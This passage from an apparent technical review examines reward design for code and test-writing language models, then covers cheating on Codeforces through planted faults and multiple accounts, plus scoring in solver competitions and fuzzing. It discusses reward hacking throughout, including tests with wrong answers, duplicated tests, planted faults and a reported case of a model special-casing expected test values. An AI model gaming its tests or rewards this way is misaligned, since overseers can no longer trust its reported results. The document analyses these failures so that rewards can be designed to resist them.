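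The kind of training mattered too. Training Qwen3-30B-Thinking to imitate a stronger model's correct rankings made it a better judge, but its single-attempt score stayed at 65.4%. Rewarding it only for putting a correct program first also did little to improve the programs it wrote. Jiao and colleagues suggest that ranking the whole group teaches the model more about what separates correct code from faulty code.

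The model has few ways to game DuST's reward because the programs and tests are fixed before training starts. It can't add or repeat witnesses, and it can increase its reward only by predicting the labels better. But if the tests consistently miss some fault, the model will learn to treat programs with that fault as correct.

### Rewarding valid tests that expose a fault

A model that writes tests has more control over its reward. If every valid test earns the same reward, the model can keep writing trivial tests. If it earns a reward whenever a program fails, it can write tests with wrong expected answers.

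*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, introduces the two requirements one after the other. In the first stage, the model sees a task and a program and writes a test, consisting of an input and the expected output. The reward is 1 if a trusted solution produces that output and the test isn't copied from the task description. Once about 75% of the model's tests are valid, training moves to the second stage, where the model sees a program known to be faulty. The reward is then 1 only if the trusted solution passes the new test and the faulty program fails it, so each reward is for one witness against one program.

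The same model also learns to write programs, but its reward for this depends on the tests that come with the dataset. Otherwise the model could raise its programming score by writing easy tests for itself.

On TACO, another set of competition problems, the 7B model solved 14.4% of problems in one attempt before training. Choosing among 16 programs with its own tests brought this to 18.7%. After training, the figures were 24.1% and 35.4%. A comparison with a smaller 1.5B model separates the two skills:

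| What the 1.5B model trained on | One attempt | Best of 16, chosen with its own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Writing programs | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| Writing tests | 7.9 | 15.4 |
| Both | 12.3 | 20.5 |

Learning to write programs barely improved the model's ability to choose between them, but learning to write tests raised its score from 5.8% to 15.4% when it could choose between programs. Its score on single attempts improved only a little.

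The 7B model's tests helped less when it was trained only on the first stage, for validity. Adding them to a public test then raised its best-of-16 score on TACO from 35.8% to 36.7%. With both stages, the score rose from 36.3% to 39.4%. TACO has no public tests, so Xu and colleagues used the first hidden test as the public one.

Starting with the second stage also worked badly. The 1.5B model received almost no reward for long periods because it had to write a valid test and find a real fault at the same time. This shows that the reward is hard to earn at first, but not what happens when tests don't have to be valid, since the second stage still requires valid tests.

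*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the need for a trusted solution. Its method, CURE, runs a batch of generated programs on generated tests and some known tests, and uses the results to reward both programs and tests. Training raised coding accuracy by 5.3% and best-of-N accuracy by 9.0% for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Code-A1* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but trains a code model and a test model as adversaries.

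### What happens when failures alone earn points

The closest experiment to rewarding failures alone comes from Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoEvo*. Their system doesn't train a model. It repeatedly asks a language model for new programs and tests, and keeps those that score best against each other. They compared four ways of scoring tests:

- The failure rate is the share of programs that fail the test.
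- The pass rate is the share that pass it.
- Confidence is a pass rate in which better programs count for more.
- The Pareto method looks for tests that combine high confidence with a pass rate near 50%, then removes those with below-average confidence.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the programs and tests for 80 recent LeetCode problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One program picked at random | 44.0% |
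| Evolving programs but not tests | 51.8% |
| Evolving both, tests scored by failure rate | 37.0% |
| Evolving both, tests scored by pass rate | 51.5% |
| Evolving both, tests scored by confidence | 51.5% |
| Evolving both, Pareto method | 55.8% |

Scoring tests by their failure rate was worse than picking a program at random, because a wrong test can score higher than a valid one. Among P4, P5 and P6, only P5 fails a valid test of input 0, so that test's failure rate is one third. All three fail a wrong test that expects the output 5 for that input, so it gets the highest possible score. Li, Yu and colleagues found that wrong tests came to dominate the pool, which then no longer gave the programs useful feedback. The number games described earlier couldn't show this effect because their tests are never wrong.

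Scoring by pass rate avoided the collapse but did no better than leaving the tests unchanged. The Pareto method solved about three more problems than the next best option. This margin is small, especially since the five repetitions covered only the final choice of program and its evaluation, not the whole search.

### Which forms of gaming have appeared

The takeover by wrong tests is the clearest case. Some generated tests were wrong by accident and the scoring rule kept them, so it happened without a model learning to cheat. The Pareto method reduced the problem, but the share of valid tests still declined slightly after peaking in the second round, possibly because the method also accepts lower-confidence tests that separate programs well.

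Wrong tests also damage programs that are revised to pass them. Li, Yu and colleagues tried three methods that revise a program after it fails a test, using tests written by the same model. For DeepSeek-V3, picking an unrevised program at random solved 69.0% of problems, while the three repair methods solved between 47.5% and 62.5%, because feedback from wrong tests led to revisions that moved programs towards wrong answers.

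The same risk exists in training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined a dataset built from a model's own programs and tests, and found that only 48% of the programs were correct according to a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. That figure depends on the larger model's judgment, but it suggests that passing tests written by the same model is weak evidence that a program is correct.

The model could also earn an easy reward by copying an example from the task description. Xu and colleagues block tests that exactly match one, but they don't report how often the model tried this. A slightly altered example would get past the filter, though in the second stage it would also have to expose the faulty program.

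The experiments don't show whether models learn to write near-duplicate tests. The two-stage reward doesn't discourage this, because a test gets the same reward whether or not the model has written a similar one for another program. If they do, near-duplicate tests would count several times when the system chooses a program by the number of tests it passes.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this choice, but it assumes that the tests are independent. If there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K tests, the chance of choosing a faulty program is at most

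(N − 1) e^(−K(δ − α)²/2).

Here α is the share of tests that are wrong, and δ is the chance that a test is valid and exposes the faulty program that is hardest to expose. With 16 programs, the bound falls below 5% only if δ − α is at least 0.84 for 16 tests, or 0.42 for 64. Near-duplicate tests make the effective number of tests smaller than K.

Increasing the number of tests from 16 to 64 raised the 7B model's score on TACO only from 35.4% to 36.4%. The gain could be small because the tests overlap or because there are too few correct programs to choose from. Counting the distinct faults that the tests expose would help distinguish these explanations.

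Each response in this experiment contains only one test, which limits another kind of gaming. Xu and colleagues warn that a model writing several tests at once could exploit a reward for the number of valid tests by writing many easy ones, or a reward for the share of valid tests by writing a few safe ones. They give this risk as a reason for not training on several tests per response, but they did not measure it.

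Developers have, however, seen programs that special-case known tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports that the model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the general problem, and attributes this to reward hacking during training. The experiments on preference pairs and test writers described above don't show how often this happens.

The choice of reward affects how much a model gains by special-casing tests. Suppose a task has 16 tests, three of which appear in its description. A program that handles only those three gets 19% of the maximum reward if the reward is the pass rate, and nothing if it has to pass every test. Zeng and colleagues reward only programs that pass every test when they train models to write programs, even though they base their preference pairs on pass rates. This removes the benefit of special-casing a few tests,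 but a correct program gets no reward if even one test is wrong.

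## Records of contests, solver competitions and bug counts

Programming contests have long rewarded people for finding inputs on which a rival's program fails, and contestants have had years to look for ways to exploit the rules. Most evidence of abuse comes from contestants' posts, which show what tricks people have tried but not how often.

### What a failing input earns

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, calls an attempt to break someone else's program a hack. Under the default rules posted by MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, a round lasts two hours, and the system divides the contestants at random into rooms of about 40. During the round, it runs each program only on a small set of tests called pretests. Contestants whose program passes can lock it, giving up the right to change it, and can then read the programs that others in their room submitted for the same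 problem.

A contestant who spots a mistake in another contestant's program can try to hack it by submitting an input that should make it fail. The system ignores inputs that break the constraints in the problem statement and runs the program on all others. If the hack succeeds, the hacker gains 100 points and the program's author loses all their points for the problem. If it fails, the hacker loses 50 points. After the round, the system runs the remaining programs on a larger set of tests to determine which count as correct.

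Topcoder, another contest platform, gives contestants a separate challenge phase of 15 minutes online or 10 minutes on site. Topcoder awards 50 points for a successful challenge and deducts 25 for a failed one, so both amounts are half those on Codeforces. If a hack succeeds with probability p, a Codeforces contestant gains on average

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points, which is positive only if p is above one third. The threshold is the same on Topcoder. It discourages people from submitting random inputs in the hope that one will work, much like the fee for false witnesses discussed earlier.

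A hack proves less than a witness does, because the system checks that the target program fails on the input but not that the hacker's own program passes it. Contestants may even continue hacking after someone has broken their own locked program. A contestant could therefore earn 100 points by exposing a fault that their own program shares. Turning hacks into preference labels would require running both programs on each input.

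Codeforces also ignores further hacks against a program that someone has already hacked. A thousand variants of one failing input therefore earn 100 points in total, which removes the simplest reason to produce them. If the program's author hasn't locked the problem, they can submit a new version. Under earlier Codeforces rules, the new version has to pass the pretests and the hacking input, which its author can't see. A second hack against the same person then usually requires a different fault or an incomplete repair.

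A hack can even help the person whose program it breaks. Suppose someone submits a faulty program 20 minutes into a round for a problem that starts at 500 points and loses 2 points a minute. The program passes the pretests and provisionally earns 460 points. If nobody hacks it, it fails the final tests and the author gets nothing for the problem. If someone hacks it and the author submits a correct version 60 minutes into the round, the author gets 380 points minus a penalty of 50 for the earlier attempt, or 330.

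### Programs written to fail

The penalty for failed hacks deters hackers who are unsure whether an input will work, but someone who wrote the target program can be certain. In *The story of cheating*, a Codeforces user describes a plan to exploit this with two accounts. The first submits a correct program modified to print a wrong answer when the input is a secret number, such as 69696969. The second account, in the same room, hacks it with that number and earns 100 points. The first then resubmits the program with a new secret number.

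The user estimated that each repetition would take about 30 seconds. Ninety minutes would allow 180 hacks worth 18,000 points, as much as 36 problems with a starting value of 500 points each. All the penalties for resubmitting would fall on the first account, whose score didn't matter. The limit of one hack per program wouldn't prevent this, because each new version counts as a new target.

Random room assignment was the main obstacle. Codeforces sorts contestants into divisions by rating, and the user wrote that contests in Division 1, the strongest, usually had at most 20 rooms. With 21 accounts, at least two would have to share a room. A commenter pointed out that far fewer would often be enough. If accounts are assigned at random to 20 rooms, the chance that at least two of six accounts share a room is about 56%. Another commenter suggested registering repeatedly until two accounts were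 in the same room, since each registration drew a new room.

The user entered about 30 accounts in a Division 2 contest, where they held most of the places from 3rd to 30th before the final tests. The administrators banned the accounts before they could reach Division 1, so the user never earned the intended points. Commenters allege, without confirmation from the organisers, that two other people carried out the trick, one with eight or nine hacks and the other with 35. At the usual 100 points per hack, 35 hacks would be worth 3,500 points.

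Commenters also doubted that the plan could have worked for long. Anyone who reads the program can see the secret number, the rules forbid making code deliberately hard to read, and repeated hacks between the same two accounts look suspicious. These are good reasons to expect organisers to catch a large fraud, but there is less reason to expect them to catch someone who needs only two or three extra hacks and spreads them over several accounts.

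Other contestants have found similar programs by looking through the lists of successful hacks. Brian_Hsu (2021), in *Somebody Cheated at Educational Codeforces Round 120*, lists nine almost identical submissions from one account and concludes that the same person then hacked them from other accounts. The example he shows gives wrong answers when the input contains exactly 67 cases. Zaoly (2023), in *What if “landmine codes” occur in hackable Codeforces contests?*, reports another deliberate fault in a Division 4 round.

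In a Division 3 round, XoXoHarsh found a program with a special case for the string "farazf", which had nothing to do with the task. In another Division 3 round, akshar_ found a program with a better-hidden fault, which appeared only if the string 100100 came immediately after 001001. A test with either string alone would have missed it.

Hacks earned no points in any of these four rounds, according to replies under several of the posts. One commenter suggested that people plant such faults to practise using the hacking system or to boast of a successful hack. The apparent owner of the program that akshar_ found replied that it wasn't cheating because there was nothing to gain, but apologised for wasting the server's resources. Another contestant disagreed about a similar case, because using two accounts in one contest breaks the rules even when hacks earn no points. So removing the points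 protects the standings but doesn't stop people from planting faults.

### Why checking the verdict doesn't help

A hack that exploits a planted fault still gives a true result. The input is valid, the target program fails on it, and the hacker's program will normally be right, so rechecking the verdict can't reveal that the fault was planted. A preference label favoring the hacker's program would also be accurate, since a correct program is better than one that fails on a secret number.

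The problem arises because only the person who submitted the input gets credit. If a contest instead ran every hacking input on every program and ranked contestants by the number of inputs passed, every program without the planted fault would pass the secret input. The accomplice would then gain an advantage only over the account that planted the fault. A method that searches for different inputs for each pair of programs doesn't have this protection. It might find the secret input when comparing the accomplice's program with the faulty one, but miss it when comparing other programs with the faulty one. Under Copeland's rule, only the accomplice would then get a win over the faulty program.

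Even on a common pool, many planted inputs can hide real differences between programs. The rule that Zeng and colleagues use for training data prefers one program over another only if their pass rates differ by at least 40 percentage points. Suppose program A passes all 16 tests and B passes 8. The gap is 50 points, so the rule prefers A. If someone adds 16 inputs that both programs pass, A stays at 100% but B rises to 75%. The gap is now 25 points, so the rule discards the pair and the training data loses an informative example, even though A still ranks above B.

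The same incentive can arise when one language model writes both programs and tests. Suppose the model gains g for exposing a fault and loses l for having written the faulty program. If both amounts count towards its reward, planting a fault increases that reward whenever g is greater than l. On Codeforces, l is close to zero for a disposable account. If separate models write the programs and the tests, and each learns only from its own reward, the programmer isn't rewarded for helping the tester. Another safeguard is to take the faulty programs from a source that the test writer can't influence.

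The contest reports are about people, so they don't show that language models plant faults in this way. They do suggest where to look if a model's count of witnesses rises suddenly. Brian_Hsu noticed that nine submissions differed in one line, and XoXoHarsh noticed a constant that the task gave no reason to include. An automated system could flag both patterns, as well as any witness whose input appears word for word in the losing program. Comparing only outputs would miss all of this because the evidence is in the code.

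### Limits on hacks after a contest

Codeforces later added uphacking, a phase in which people can hack programs after a contest ends. MikeMirzayanov announced that Division 1 contestants could hack any solution from almost any contest for a week. Codeforces automatically adds each successful input to the problem's tests, so future programs have to pass it too. Each solution can still be successfully hacked only once, and the rules forbid hacking programs with deliberate mistakes. Mirzayanov cites the risk of such hacks as the reason for not opening the phase to everyone.

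A program from the contest keeps its official verdict even after a successful uphack, so finding the failing input improves the tests without changing who won. Some commenters wanted to rank the best hackers or give them points on their profiles. One replied that such an incentive would add far too many tests and slow the site down significantly. Both views were reasonable, since a reward for useful tests would also reward useless ones unless someone checked what each test added.

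The phase also relies on the organisers' own solution being right. Users explain in the comments that the system compares a program's output with that of the author's solution, and that it reports a failure if the official solutions disagree. People then have to find out which one is wrong. Having a person check avoids recording a false witness, since counting such a disagreement as a successful hack could penalise a correct program. The check doesn't help if all the official solutions make the same mistake.

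Even with a limit of one hack per solution, the displayed number of hacks can rise without anyone finding a new fault. After a round with an open hacking phase, portajohn was shown as having three successful hacks, although he had used only two different attacks. The third repeated an earlier input against another submission by the same person. Other users replied that all accepted submissions are valid targets in this phase and that the hacks earn no points. To avoid counting such repeats, a cap for each program has to come with some way of recognising that two programs are almost the same.

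### One fault in fifteen programs

Honest hacks can also distort a ranking when many people make the same mistake. In *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming*, Um_nik (2024) guesses that 99% of hacks during rounds happen when the organisers have missed a popular wrong solution. He imagines that each room has about 15 programs with the same fault. Whoever notices it first can break all 15 and earn 1,500 points, which he considers unrelated to skill at solving problems.

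He states that he did no research on the 99% figure, and other contestants dispute his picture of hacking. One frequent hacker replied that most of his own recent hacks broke confused attempts or programs that were far too slow. The scoring problem doesn't depend on that figure. One failing input that breaks 15 programs can count as 15 successes, even though finding it took only one insight.

The result also depends on who else is in the room. If two contestants solve the same problems at the same speed and both would recognise the fault, one in a room with 15 faulty programs can finish up to 1,500 points ahead of one in a room with none. The contestants who wrote the faulty programs lose their points whether or not anyone hacks them, provided the final tests include a suitable input, but a hacker can gain points only from faulty programs in the same room.

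djm03178, who says he loves the concept of hacking, makes the same complaint about luck and proposes ending hacks during rounds. He would replace them with a phase of one to three hours after every rated contest, in which people could hack programs from any room. He adds that strong pretests now leave few programs to break, and that the system helps people cheat in another way. Contestants can lock a problem, read someone else's correct program and pass it on to others, which makes it harder to find out who started sharing solutions.

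Letting every contestant examine every program would remove the luck of room assignment, but some programs would still get more scrutiny than others. Other contestants object that people would concentrate on those who placed above them, and that well-known competitors would face more attempts. If hacks earned points, the phase would also become a race to find the most faulty programs first. A system that compares language models' programs can avoid these problems by searching equally hard for failing inputs in each program and running every such input on all of them.

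### Ranking solvers on a shared set of problems

Solver competitions compare programs that, for example, prove theorems or solve scheduling problems. They avoid pair-specific inputs because the organisers can run every program on the same problems with the same time limit. One solver subsumes another if it dominates the other on these problems.

Subsumption shows when one solver would add nothing to another, which a ranking by problems solved can't show. Suppose solver A solves 80 problems, B solves 75 of those 80, and C solves only 20, but 15 of them are problems that A can't solve. The ranking is A, B, C. Someone who can run two solvers should choose A and C, which together solve 95 problems. B would add nothing to A, because A subsumes B.

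These relations depend on the chosen time limit. With a limit of one minute, A may subsume B because B has not had time to solve the harder problems. With ten minutes, B may solve a problem that A never solves, and the two become incomparable.

Some scoring methods compare solvers on each problem instead of just counting the problems they solve. One gives a solver a point for every rival it beats on a problem, for example by finishing faster. This works like a Borda count with problems as voters. The totals can't form a cycle, but they do depend on which solvers enter.

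Suppose solver A finishes before solver B on three problems and after it on two. A wins 3 points to 2. The team behind B then enters C, a slightly slower copy of B.

| Solver | Order on problems 1–3 | Order on problems 4–5 | Total with A and B only | Total with C as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 2 | 7 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2 |

B now comes first, although it hasn't become faster on any problem and A still beats it on three out of five. B gains five points because C finishes behind it on every problem, while A gains only three because C finishes ahead of it on problems 4 and 5. A team that can enter several versions of its solver can gain from this without submitting any wrong results. Allowing only one entry per team would prevent the obvious version of the trick, but two teams could still submit similar programs.

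If the outcomes are only solved or unsolved, the method can be made safe by giving half a point to each solver in a tie. Let m be the number of problems, n the number of solvers, S the number that a given solver solves, and T the sum of these numbers over all solvers. That solver's total is then

(m(n − 1) + nS − T)/2.

Only S differs between solvers, so their order always matches the number of problems solved. Adding or removing a solver changes the totals but never the order of the others.

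Leaving out the half points breaks this guarantee. Suppose A solves problems 1, 2 and 3, and B solves problems 4 and 5. With one point per win and none for a tie, A leads by 3 to 2. If an exact copy of A enters, A and the copy each score 3, because they beat only B. B beats both of them on two problems and scores 4, so it comes first despite solving the fewest problems. This would happen often if programs written by language models were scored this way, since a model can easily produce the same program several times.

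### Counting crashes, bugs and artificial faults

Fuzzers generate test inputs automatically, and it is not obvious what to count as one discovery. Crashes are easy to detect because no one has to work out the right output. But a fuzzer can trigger the same bug in thousands of ways, so there may be far more crashing inputs than bugs.

Testers can group crashes by the path the program took through its code, or by the functions that were running when it crashed. Either method can count one bug several times if the program reaches it by different routes. Grouping by functions can also merge two bugs that cause a crash in the same place, so the resulting count may be higher or lower than the true number of bugs.

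A more meaningful method is to repair one bug, rerun all the crashing inputs and see which still fail. Suppose fuzzer X finds 600 crashing inputs, and one repair fixes them all. Fuzzer Y finds only 12, but fixing them takes four separate repairs. Counting repairs favours Y by 4 to 1, even though X found 50 times as many crashing inputs. A model rewarded for each crash would learn to search like X.

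Codeforces hacks partly follow the same principle when a new version has to pass the inputs that broke the old one. Counting repairs is still imperfect because one large repair can replace several small ones, as the P4 example showed. Someone also has to write each repair and check that it doesn't just hide the crash.

Planted faults can also be used legitimately to evaluate tests. In mutation testing, a tester makes many small changes to a program and measures what share of the resulting faulty versions, called mutants, a set of tests exposes. This share can be misleading if many mutants are easy to expose. Suppose 80 of 100 mutants crash on every input and the other 20 each fail only on a few unusual ones. A single ordinary test exposes the 80 and scores 80%. A careful set of tests that also exposes 15 of the other 20 scores 95%, so the difference between the two looks small.

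The 80 easy mutants are redundant, because any test that exposes one of the other 20 exposes them as well. Without them, the ordinary test scores 0% and the careful set scores 75%. If a model is trained to write tests and rewarded for the share of faulty programs it exposes, 80 programs that always crash give it most of the reward for any valid test, and little reason to search for tests that expose the others.
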